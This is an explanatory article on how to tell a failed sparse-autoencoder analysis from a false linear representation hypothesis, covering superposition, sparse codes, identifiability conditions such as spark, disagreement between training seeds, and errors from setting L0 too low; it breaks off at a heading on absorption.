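# Telling apart a failed interpretability method from a false linear representation hypothesis

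## What the linear representation hypothesis claims and how researchers test it

A language model is a neural network that converts text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer. The linear representation hypothesis is that properties of the text (such as its language, its tone, or whether it mentions a dog) correspond to fixed directions in the space of those lists, which the network scales and adds together. If this is true, a researcher who knows the directions can read off what information the network holds about its input, and can change the network's behaviour by adding or removing one of them. Much of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, starts from this assumption.

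In 2013, before the hypothesis had its name, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between a language model's vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between its vectors for "man" and "woman", as if gender were a direction. The current usage of the name goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues counted two new papers with the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A substantial share of that work assumes the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it.

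The linear representation hypothesis is hard to test because researchers rarely know in advance which directions to look for. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns a list of candidate directions from the recorded activity of the network being studied. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) notes that even autoencoders that differ only in their random seed learn different features. Often, an expected feature is missing from the list or appears only in fragments. Either the network being studied does not store that feature as a direction, and the hypothesis fails in that case, or the direction is there and the method missed it.

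### Activations, directions and sparse codes

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The hypothesis, in its additive form, is that an activation h is a weighted sum:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Each a is a direction, the same for every input. Each z is a weight that depends on the input and measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. Researchers call the list of directions a dictionary and each direction an atom. The weights for an input form a code, which is sparse when most of them are zero. L0 is the number of nonzero weights.

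Take a layer with only four neurons, in which a network stores five features.

| Feature | Direction | Weight for one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| written in French | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 |
| about sport | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| about money | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| contains computer code | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| is a question | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 2 |

The sentence is a question in French, so its activation is 3 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 2 × (½, ½, ½, ½) = (4, 1, 1, 1). The code is (3, 0, 0, 0, 2), with an L0 of 2. Reading the neurons one at a time would be misleading because the second neuron has the value 1, although the sentence has nothing to do with sport.

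That stray 1 comes from overlap between directions. Four dimensions have room for only four mutually perpendicular directions, so a fifth must overlap with some of the others. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it in small trained networks, where the feature directions formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. Features stored this way interfere with each other, and the interference is tolerable only while few of them are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, a simple rule that discards negative readings recovers it exactly. When all three are equally active, they cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input with no features.

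Sparsity also decides between rival descriptions. The activation (4, 1, 1, 1) equals 4, 1, 1 and 1 times the first four atoms, a code with four non-zero entries and no question in it. The code with two entries is the sparser one, and with this dictionary no other code of two or fewer entries fits. (Larger dictionaries offer no such guarantee without further conditions on the atoms and the data.)

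One part of the claim that representations add together is easy to check directly. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both together. The sum of the first two activations was close to the third. Across ten such examples, the sum was significantly more similar to the activation for the combined picture than the two single-object activations were to each other (p < 10⁻⁵). The same comparison on raw pixels found no significant difference (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples is a small sample. The test also requires someone to name the parts beforehand, so it cannot produce a list of the directions in a network.

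### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to supply that list without labels. Its encoder turns an activation h into a code ẑ in a single pass, and its decoder rebuilds an approximate activation ĥ from the code:

ẑ = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dẑ + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a simple non-linear function that sets many entries to zero. The most common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are the atoms of the learned dictionary. A latent is one entry of the code, paired with its column of D.

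Training adjusts all of these numbers, over a large sample of activations, to make the following loss small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(ẑ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty S, weighted by λ, on codes that are not sparse. The two terms conflict. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) observes that, for a given training method and dictionary size, making codes sparser usually makes the reconstruction of activations less faithful. The loss does not include the true features, because nobody knows them. A low loss means that the SAE describes activations accurately with sparse codes. Researchers have to assume separately that the sparsest accurate description uses the network's own directions.

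The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity.

- The original ReLU version uses an L1 penalty, the sum of the sizes of the entries, which drives weak entries to zero but also shrinks the strong ones.
- TopK SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, have no penalty and keep only the k largest entries for each input.
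- BatchTopK SAEs, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, keep the n × k largest entries across a batch of n inputs, so that one input can use more latents than another.
- JumpReLU SAEs, the subject of *Jumping Ahead*, set an entry to zero unless it passes a threshold learned separately for each latent, and penalise L0 itself.
- Matryoshka SAEs, due to Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, can use BatchTopK selection for sparsity, and add the requirement that the first m latents reconstruct the activation on their own, for several nested values of m.

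The L1 version usually holds every atom at length 1, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain. Without a constraint on length, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every entry of the code and doubling the length of every atom.

An SAE with the right atoms can still reconstruct activations badly if its encoder assigns them the wrong values. Suppose an SAE for the four-neuron layer had exactly the right five atoms, and its encoder projected the activation onto each of them. For the sentence above, the projections would be 4, 1, 1, 1 and 3.5. TopK with k = 2 would keep the right two latents but assign them 4 and 3.5 instead of 3 and 2, so the reconstruction would be (5.75, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75) instead of (4, 1, 1, 1). Training can reduce such errors by giving the encoder different weights from the decoder.

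Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, and that number is not an estimate of how many features the model has. Gao and colleagues, for example, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Shi and colleagues cite a caution from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, who wrote that even 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

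### Strong and weak forms

*Toy Models of Superposition* left open how many features the hypothesis covers. As Lee and colleagues recount, Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that the wording has two readings. The strong reading is that linear directions represent all the features neural networks use, and the weak reading is that they represent some of them.

A single counterexample would refute the strong form, which says that all features are directions, and researchers have reported several, such as days of the week laid out in a circle. The weak form, which says that some features are directions, has plenty of support. For example, Adly Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up pushed the model's output towards the bridge. But it is hard to see what could count against the weak form, since it allows for features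 that are not directions.

Lee and colleagues point out that evidence about one feature does not carry over to another, even when the two share a name. One study of "gender" examined pairs of words like "king" and "queen", while another examined gender bias in sentences about nurses. They add that language models keep changing, and a result about one need not hold for its successor. Most papers that cite the hypothesis nevertheless rely on the weak form. This fits poorly with the use of SAEs, which try to reconstruct whole activations from a few atoms and so need much more than some features to be linear.

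### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. They instead ask about one feature at a time and fix everything the answer could depend on: the model, the layer, the feature (as a rule that gives the correct value for every input), the dataset of inputs, a loss that scores errors, and a tolerance ε. They call the feature linearly represented if some matrix W and offset b make the average loss between Wh + b and the correct value at most ε.

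For a feature with a few possible values, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is 1 minus the accuracy. A linear classifier that is right 99% of the time meets a tolerance of 0.01 but not one of 0.005. Researchers therefore have to choose a tolerance before they can tell whether even a very good score is good enough.

The choice of feature can matter far more. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to read one feature from activations. Probes for whether a disc was black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth layer of the same model. A researcher who had tested only for black and white could easily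 have reported a non-linear representation.

Changing the dataset can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe, an older set of word vectors, which scored 75% on one collection of analogies like the king and queen one, and below 30% on a larger collection. Theorists have shown that training promotes linear structure in the last layer of a language model, but experimenters find it most clearly in the middle layers, and researchers have not settled on an explanation.

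The definition makes refutation possible, but only for one feature at a time, and researchers have to name the feature before they can test it. Even many such results would not explain how a network represents things in general.

Peng and colleagues instead keep the claim global, postulating that every activation h of a given model is a weighted sum of atoms, h = Az. Here A is the matrix of atoms, z has at most K non-zero weights, and the atoms are distinct enough for h to determine z. They then derive how SAEs should behave if this is true. Many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. SAEs trained on different text should share many features. A large enough SAE should contain both a general feature and its special cases, even when a medium-sized one no longer has the general feature.

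Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. Pairs of SAEs trained on different data shared 26 to 59% of their features. Under the same comparison, principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't use sparsity, mostly gave no shared features and never more than 15%. For three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species), recovery at every level was highest at one of the two largest SAE sizes.

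Unlike the weak form, these predictions could have failed, but the results are still indirect evidence. About 30% of the features did not persist, and some of the agreement between dictionaries might come from a bias that all SAEs share, though the comparison with principal component analysis makes it unlikely that just any decomposition would have done as well. The derivation also requires a suitable sparsity setting, so if the SAEs had disagreed, a defender of the postulate could have blamed the setting.

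### Represented, accessible, used

The definition that Lee and colleagues propose is about whether a linear function of the activation yields the feature's value, while the weighted sum at the start describes how that value enters the activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the two properties different names. Linear representation means that activations are weighted sums of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector whose inner product with the activation is within ε of the feature's value. When activations are weighted sums, linear accessibility is the stronger requirement, and it takes more dimensions.

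In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features satisfy the additive hypothesis exactly, but a linear probe would still score badly on both. A single number h = z₁ − z₂ stores two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A non-linear probe that takes the positive part of h as the first feature and the positive part of −h as the second is wrong only when both features are present. It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear probe recovers half of the variance, however rare the features are.

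A good linear probe's vector need not point along the feature's direction. In the four-neuron layer, the direction for French is (1, 0, 0, 0). A probe with that vector gives 4 for the French question, where the true weight is 3, because the question feature also contributes. The probe (1, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓) cancels that contribution and gives 3, but a sentence about sport now lowers the reading. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that directions and probes are different kinds of object. Doubling the scale of the first neuron doubles the first entry of every direction, but the first entry of every probe must halve to give the same readings. The angle between an SAE's atom and a probe is therefore weaker evidence than it looks about whether they match.

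Neither property shows that the network uses the feature, because an activation can contain readable information that later layers ignore. To test for use, a researcher has to edit the activation so that the feature takes another value, and check that the output changes accordingly. The second half of Lee and colleagues' definition requires this. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which detection and use differ. Wes Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that detect French text in language models of several sizes. Removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

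SAEs are supposed to recover the directions themselves from a sample of activations, a separate goal that Shi and colleagues call identification. A feature can be readable even when the activations do not determine the dictionary behind them, so a probe can succeed on a feature that an SAE fails to find.

### What a null result leaves open

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE, searches its latents for an expected feature, and finds nothing. The linear representation hypothesis alone does not predict that the SAE would find that feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, states that neither linear representation nor superposition guarantees that a particular learned dictionary will recover the intended concepts. Similarly, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that what an SAE does find reflects the assumptions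 built into it as well as the network's behaviour. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a null result and interprets it as a measure of the gap between what sparse coding can recover in principle and what SAEs recover in practice, without claiming that recovery is impossible.

An SAE can score well on reconstruction and sparsity and still reveal nothing about the network. Gao and colleagues describe an imaginary SAE with unlimited latents, exactly one of which is active per input. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading its atoms densely through the space. They also check for known features by measuring how well any single latent predicts a labelled property, but they acknowledge that this check depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

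At least seven explanations are therefore available when an expected feature fails to appear, and only the first counts against the hypothesis.

1. No sparse linear code exists, because the activations at that layer are not sums of a few fixed directions.
2. Several sparse codes fit the activations equally well, and training arrived at one that does not match the network's features.
3. Another code scores better on the training objective than the true one does, for instance by using a single latent for "red triangle" where the network has "red" and "triangle".
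4. The true code would score best, but training stopped at a worse solution.
5. The dictionary contains the right atoms, but the encoder assigns the wrong weights to them.
6. The researcher looked for the wrong feature, as with black and white discs in Othello.
7. The SAE did recover the feature, and the researcher's measure failed to register it.

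## Why the same activations can have many sparse codes

The equation h = Az does not determine which dictionary A a network uses. For any invertible matrix M,

h = Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

so a different dictionary, AM, gives exactly the same activations when its codes are M⁻¹z. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out, researchers can interpret a code as the network's own features only if they add some principle that selects one solution from the many that fit.

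Sparsity is the usual principle for choosing between dictionaries. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores "French" along (1, 0) and "about sport" along (0, 1), and no sentence in the data is both. A French sentence with weight 3 has the activation (3, 0). Rotating these two directions, the dictionary's atoms, by 45 degrees gives (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The rotated dictionary also reconstructs (3, 0), as 2.12 times its first atom minus 2.12 times its second, but it uses two non-zero weights for every sentence, while the original uses one.

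Sparsity does not determine the order or scale of the atoms, because swapping two atoms along with their weights, or doubling an atom and halving its weights, leaves the number of non-zero weights unchanged. These ambiguities are harmless, so researchers call a dictionary identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one solution up to reordering and rescaling.

But if every sentence were both French and about sport, the original and the rotated dictionary would both need two weights per sentence, so sparsity would not distinguish them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties. Code-level identifiability means that, for a known dictionary, each activation has only one sufficiently sparse code. Dictionary identifiability means that the activations allow only one dictionary.

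### One code for a known dictionary

When a dictionary has more atoms than the activation has dimensions, some combination of atoms sums to zero. In the four-neuron layer of the previous section, adding half of each of the first four atoms and subtracting the fifth gives zero. Adding any nonzero multiple of these coefficients to a code changes the code but not the activation. The activation for the French question therefore has infinitely many codes, including the two already given.

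Whether a sparse code is unique depends on the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, prove that if the spark is greater than 2k, an activation has at most one code with k or fewer non-zero entries. If two different codes of this kind gave the same activation, their difference would give zero using at most 2k atoms. This is impossible, because the spark is the fewest atoms that can give zero, and it is greater than 2k.

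Any four atoms in the four-neuron layer's dictionary are linearly independent, so its spark is 5. Because 5 is more than twice two, a code with two active features is unique, so no other code with two or fewer active features fitted the French question.

In the plane, the condition soon fails. Take the atoms e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and d = (1, 1)/√2. Any two of them are independent, but e₁ + e₂ = √2 d, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active atom are unique, because 3 is greater than 2. For codes with two active atoms the spark would have to be greater than 4, and the activation (2, 1) has three of them:

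| Weight on e₁ | Weight on e₂ | Weight on d | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| 0 | −1 | 2.83 | 3.83 |

A ReLU SAE allows only non-negative weights, which rules out the last row. An L1 penalty would then favour e₁ and d, whose weights have the smallest sum, even if e₁ and e₂ had produced the activation.

In n dimensions the spark is at most n + 1, and directions drawn at random reach that maximum with probability 1. With random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, every code with up to 2,048 active features would be unique. But a trained network's directions need not be like random ones, and a single small group of linearly dependent directions lowers the spark. If the directions for three related features lie in one plane, the spark of the whole dictionary is at most 3.

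Computing the spark means searching through subsets of atoms, which is infeasible at this size. The coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, is much easier to compute, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. In the four-neuron layer μ is ½, so this bound is 3, which guarantees uniqueness for codes with one active feature but not two. Any dictionary of 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.015, so the bound can't guarantee uniqueness for codes with more than 33 active features.

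Spark also assumes exact activations, whereas SAEs always leave some error. Two codes can differ and still give activations that are too close to tell apart. The restricted isometry property deals with this. A dictionary has the property at order 2k, with a constant δ below 1, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k non-zero entries. When z is the difference between two k-sparse codes, the left-hand inequality keeps their activations apart by an amount proportional to that difference.

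Suppose two atoms of length 1 are one degree apart, so δ is at least 0.9998. Neither is a multiple of the other, so codes with one active atom are unique. But replacing one atom with the other, at weight 1, moves the activation by only 0.017. If an SAE's reconstruction error is larger than 0.017, the error gives little basis for choosing between them.

### One dictionary for the data

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes, and whether it can do so depends on the data. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved an early theorem on when the data allow only one. As Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, restate it, the theorem requires a spark greater than 2k and four properties of the codes:

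- Every code has exactly k active atoms.
- Every possible set of k atoms occurs, in at least k + 1 samples.
- Any k + 1 codes that use the same set of atoms span k dimensions, so their weights vary freely.
- Any k + 1 codes that use different sets span k + 1 dimensions.

The theorem compares the true dictionary only with others that meet the same conditions, so it doesn't rule out a less regular dictionary that fits equally well. Hillar and Sommer ruled this out for cases where the true dictionary has a spark greater than 2k and the samples are varied enough. In those cases, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the samples exactly with k-sparse codes must be the true one, up to reordering and rescaling.

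For example, when k = 2, the activations of sentences whose only active features are "French" and "question" lie in one plane, and those of sentences with only "French" and "sport" active lie in another. Given enough samples in each plane, a rival dictionary with two-entry codes must have a pair of atoms that spans the first plane and a pair that spans the second. The two planes meet in a single line, which is the direction for French.

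This argument fails when features always occur together. If every French sentence in the data is a question and every question is French, no intersection of planes isolates either direction. In the four-neuron layer, the atoms (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1) would then fit as well as the true pair. The French question, (4, 1, 1, 1), would have the weights 4 and 1 instead of 3 and 2. If the two weights also keep a fixed ratio, a single atom along (4, 1, 1, 1) is enough, and the code is sparser than the true one.

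A single English question would distinguish the two dictionaries by sparsity, because its activation, (1, 1, 1, 1), takes one atom in the true dictionary and two in the rival. A researcher who suspects that an SAE has confused two features can therefore add inputs in which one feature appears without the other, and train again.

Correlation is less of a problem if the features sometimes occur separately. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell derives conditions a dictionary must meet to be a local optimum of the L1 objective. Independent sparse features meet them whatever the angle between their directions. Strongly correlated features can meet them too, for instance if each still takes its extreme values in some samples where the other is off. But two features that are never off at the same time are unstable when their directions are closely aligned, because merging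 them carries little penalty. When Dorrell trained two-atom dictionaries on such data, the features stayed separate only where the conditions held.

The uniqueness theorems also require a lot of data. One of Hillar and Sommer's results requires k + 1 random samples for every possible set of k atoms. That is 30 samples for 5 atoms with 2 active, but about 3 × 10²⁴ for 1,000 atoms with 10 active, which is more than anyone could collect.

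These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and later work relaxes them. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) shows that some or all of the atoms can be recovered from noisy data even if the dictionary fails the spark condition, the researcher overestimates its size, or only a polynomial number of the possible sets of atoms occurs in the data. These conditions are closer to those of an SAE, but a guarantee for some atoms may not cover the feature a researcher is looking for.

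All of these theorems assume that the data are sums of fixed directions. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) examines when training would produce such activations. It studies classifiers for which the correct label probabilities are given by applying a linear map to hidden variables z, then a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as the rank of that map, every optimal network computes a linear function Az of the hidden variables, plus a part that does not affect its output. The variables are then identifiable only up to a linear map, which is the same ambiguity as the matrix M, so a single neuron may respond to a mixture of many variables. If the layer has fewer dimensions than the rank, the best network is generically non-linear, and the additive form of the hypothesis fails.

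Recovering the individual variables is a stronger kind of identifiability. Zhou and Klindt assume that z has at most k non-zero entries, and that the labels depend on z only through a compressed measurement A*z, where A* has a spark greater than 2k. They prove that A* and the network's own matrix A map exactly the same vectors to zero. The two matrices therefore have the same spark, and each activation (leaving aside the part that the output ignores) has only one k-sparse code. This result assumes that A is known, but an SAE must also learn A, which requires varied data.

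### Perfect reconstruction without the true features

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that an SAE can reach zero loss without learning any true feature, even if the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly. They assume non-negative weights and feature directions a₁, …, a_n of length 1, leave out the constant offsets, and simplify the reconstruction error by counting only inputs with a single active feature:

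L̃ = Σᵢ wᵢ‖aᵢ − Dσ(Eaᵢ)‖²

E and D are again the SAE's encoder and decoder, and wᵢ is a positive number that depends on how often feature i is active alone and how strongly. Their Theorem 3.4 states that L̃ is zero if and only if

aᵢ = Dσ(Eaᵢ) for every i.

The proof uses the fact that a sum of non-negative terms is zero only when every term is zero. The condition requires the SAE to reconstruct each true direction exactly, but no latent has to point along that direction. When the SAE has more latents than there are true features, many choices of E and D satisfy the condition.

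Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a ReLU SAE has three latents along (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, with the same directions in its encoder and decoder. The input (1, 0) activates the first two latents at 0.71 each, and the decoder combines them to give (1, 0). The input (0, 1) activates the first and third, which give (0, 1). The SAE reconstructs every non-negative combination of the two features exactly, but each latent is at least 45 degrees from both true features. Tang and colleagues show a similar case with four features, in which the loss is close to zero and none of the learned directions match the true ones.

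L̃ has no sparsity penalty, though, and the three-latent SAE uses two latents for an input that needs only one, which a TopK SAE with k = 1 could not do. Tang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a tight limit on active latents removes much of the ambiguity. They generated data from 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with about 10 active per input, and trained TopK SAEs with 16,000 latents. The SAEs recovered all the features at k = 32, 94% at k = 64 and 87% at k = 128.

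ReLU SAEs recovered none of the features in the same benchmark. Tang and colleagues interpret this as support for the theorem, but it does not show that training reached a zero-loss solution. Training might equally have stopped at a poor solution, and they prove that such stopping points also exist.

The simplified loss is also a rougher approximation of the full loss than it may appear. The two differ by at most n²C(1 − S)², where n is the number of features, C is the largest squared reconstruction error, and S is a lower bound on the probability that a feature is inactive. With 1,000 features that are each active 1% of the time, the bound is 100C, which is too large to be informative. The general point still holds because the full error is zero in the three-latent example.

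Tang and colleagues propose reducing the ambiguity with feature anchoring, a penalty that ties some latents to directions the researcher already knows. In their benchmark, anchoring raised BatchTopK SAEs' recovery of the other features from 84.8% to 89.4%. To use this on a language model, researchers would first have to find some trustworthy directions by another method.

### Agreement between training runs

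Researchers run into this problem when they train the same SAE twice from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features across seeds. Song and colleagues argued that year that the field should prioritize consistency, and reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features in TopK SAEs trained on language model activations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 30% is the share of features with a counterpart in the other run, while the 0.80 is an average over all matched pairs.

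Neither figure measures how close the SAEs came to the true features, which nobody knows for a language model. Wang, Quach and colleagues therefore also tested consistency on synthetic data in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025). They drew 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, combined them five at a time into 100,000 samples, and trained each kind of SAE from ten seeds. To compare two dictionaries, they paired atoms one to one to maximize the average cosine.

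| SAE | Match between seeds | Match with true features | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.007 |

They propose the ordered SAE, which extends the Matryoshka requirement from a few nested groups of latents to every possible one: the first latent alone, the first two, the first three, and so on. This pushes the most common features to the front.

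The linear representation hypothesis is true of these data by construction, and the seeds still disagreed, so disagreement between seeds does not refute it. The disagreement also did not arise because there were several perfect solutions. Random directions in 80 dimensions have a spark of 81, and codes with five active features need only a spark above 10 to be unique. The sample was much smaller than the 452 million that Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires, so uniqueness is likely here but not guaranteed. The true dictionary would give a loss of zero, but all the SAEs had losses above zero, so they had either stopped short of the best solution or had encoders that could not express it.

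The TopK row also shows that agreement between runs can be misleading, since its dictionaries matched each other better than they matched the truth. This would be surprising if their errors were independent, so the runs probably made some of the same errors. TopK was also more consistent than either Matryoshka version but slightly less accurate, so a researcher who used consistency to choose among the three would have picked the least accurate one.

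Ordered SAEs did best on both measures, but the advantage may not be general. In a second synthetic test, based on Song and colleagues' test, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the others. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents, they were less consistent overall than Matryoshka SAEs, though more consistent for the earliest latents. Fixing the order could not by itself have improved the match between seeds, because the measure already pairs each atom with its best counterpart regardless of position.

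Two dictionaries can disagree without either being wrong. If a network has more features than an SAE has latents, two training runs can each find a different subset of the true features.

Agreement between runs is also weak evidence, because the method itself can produce it. Principal component analysis, run twice on the same activations, normally returns the same directions, whether or not the network uses them. Two SAE runs share their data and objective, so both could merge "French" and "question" into one atom if the two always occur together. Dorrell also proves that, at an optimum of the L1 objective, no feature is active only when another one is. So if a network had one feature for base64 text and another for a special case of it, well-trained runs would agree in leaving that pair out.

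Comparing the losses of two runs as well as their atoms is more informative than comparing atoms alone. If the runs reach different dictionaries with the same loss and the same L0, the objective does not favor either one, and the researcher needs more varied data or another constraint. If one run has a clearly lower loss, the other did not fully minimize the objective.

Disagreement between dictionaries could, in principle, still count against the hypothesis. Hillar and Sommer's theorem implies that if varied activations come from a k-sparse linear code whose dictionary has a spark above 2k, only one dictionary of the true size can reconstruct them exactly with k-sparse codes. Real SAEs never reconstruct exactly, but Garfinkle and Hillar's results for noisy data suggest that, at a fixed k, dictionaries from different seeds should become more alike as their reconstruction errors shrink. If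 the errors became very small and the dictionaries still differed, then the researcher chose the wrong k or the wrong number of latents, the data were not varied enough, or the activations have no such code.

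## When the training objective prefers the wrong features

With synthetic data, a researcher can find out whether an SAE's mistakes come from its training objective. Because the researcher chose the true features, they can build a second SAE by hand, with those directions as its atoms, and compare its loss with the trained SAE's on the same data.

- If the true SAE has the higher loss, the objective is at fault, because even perfect training would not end at the true features.
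- If the losses are equal, the objective does not distinguish the two dictionaries, so the solution is not identifiable.
- If the true SAE has the lower loss, training stopped at a poor solution.

The comparison is fair only if both SAEs have the same L0 and the true SAE has an encoder that suits its atoms. Projecting an activation onto each atom gives exactly the right weights when the true directions are perpendicular, but not when they overlap, as in the four-neuron layer. With overlapping directions, a high loss might therefore come from the encoder.

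### Setting L0 too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, made this comparison on activations built from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features had random correlations, and on average 11 were active at once, so the true L0 was 11. A BatchTopK SAE with its L0 set to 11 learned the true features exactly. With L0 set to 5, every latent mixed several features, and the mean squared error over 100,000 samples was 2.73. The true SAE, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88.

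Keeping the largest projections is the best possible way to use perpendicular atoms, so the encoder did not cause this difference. With 11 features active and 5 latents allowed, the true SAE has to leave out about six features per input. If "French" and "question" often occur together, an atom for "French" that points partly towards "question" supplies part of what a missing "question" latent would have.

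Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about this, both for perpendicular features and SAEs that have no constant offsets and use the same directions in encoder and decoder. The first covers two features that sometimes occur together and an SAE that can use one latent at a time. The SAE with the lowest expected error then mixes the features. In their example, the first feature is active alone in 40% of inputs and both are active in another 40%, always with weight 1. The correct atoms give an expected error of 0.4. Turning the first atom about 34 degrees towards the second feature reduces it to 0.15. (Replacing the second atom with the sum of the two directions would reduce it to zero, because each kind of input would then have its own atom.)

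The second theorem covers any number of features and any k. If some inputs have more than k active features, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Suppose the atom for feature i is tilted by a small amount ε towards feature j. On inputs where latent i is active and feature j is present but cut off, the squared error falls by about 2εmᵢmⱼ, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the features' weights. On other inputs it rises by at most an amount proportional to ε², so the total error falls when ε is small enough. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the true features even if it starts there.

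Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also observed this in training. They generated data from five features, two of them active on average, initialized an SAE at the true dictionary, and set L0 to 1.8. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each acquired a positive component of it. The component was negative when the correlations were negative, and absent when there was no correlation. The theorem predicts a positive tilt whatever the correlation, so it does not explain the last two results. The discrepancy probably arises because the trained SAEs had offsets. An offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so tilting an atom helps only if the feature is more or less common than average when the atom's latent is active.

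Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. In the 50-feature data, the trained SAE had a lower error than the true one at L0 values below 11, so such a plot would lead a researcher to reject a perfect SAE.

SAEs trained on the same data also failed in other ways. With L0 set to 18, the SAE learned many correct latents and some mixed ones. The mixed latents cannot score better on the objective, because the true SAE already reconstructs everything. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 2 and raised it to 11, many wrong features remained. This was a failure of training, since the true features would have fitted almost perfectly at an L0 of 11.

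Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a proxy, the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms, which rises when many atoms share a component. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Probes restricted to a few latents also did best near an L0 of 200, on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Most public SAEs with a published L0 have one below 100. The results support the claim that 100 is too low more strongly than the claim that 200 is right, because the curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range.

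### Absorption

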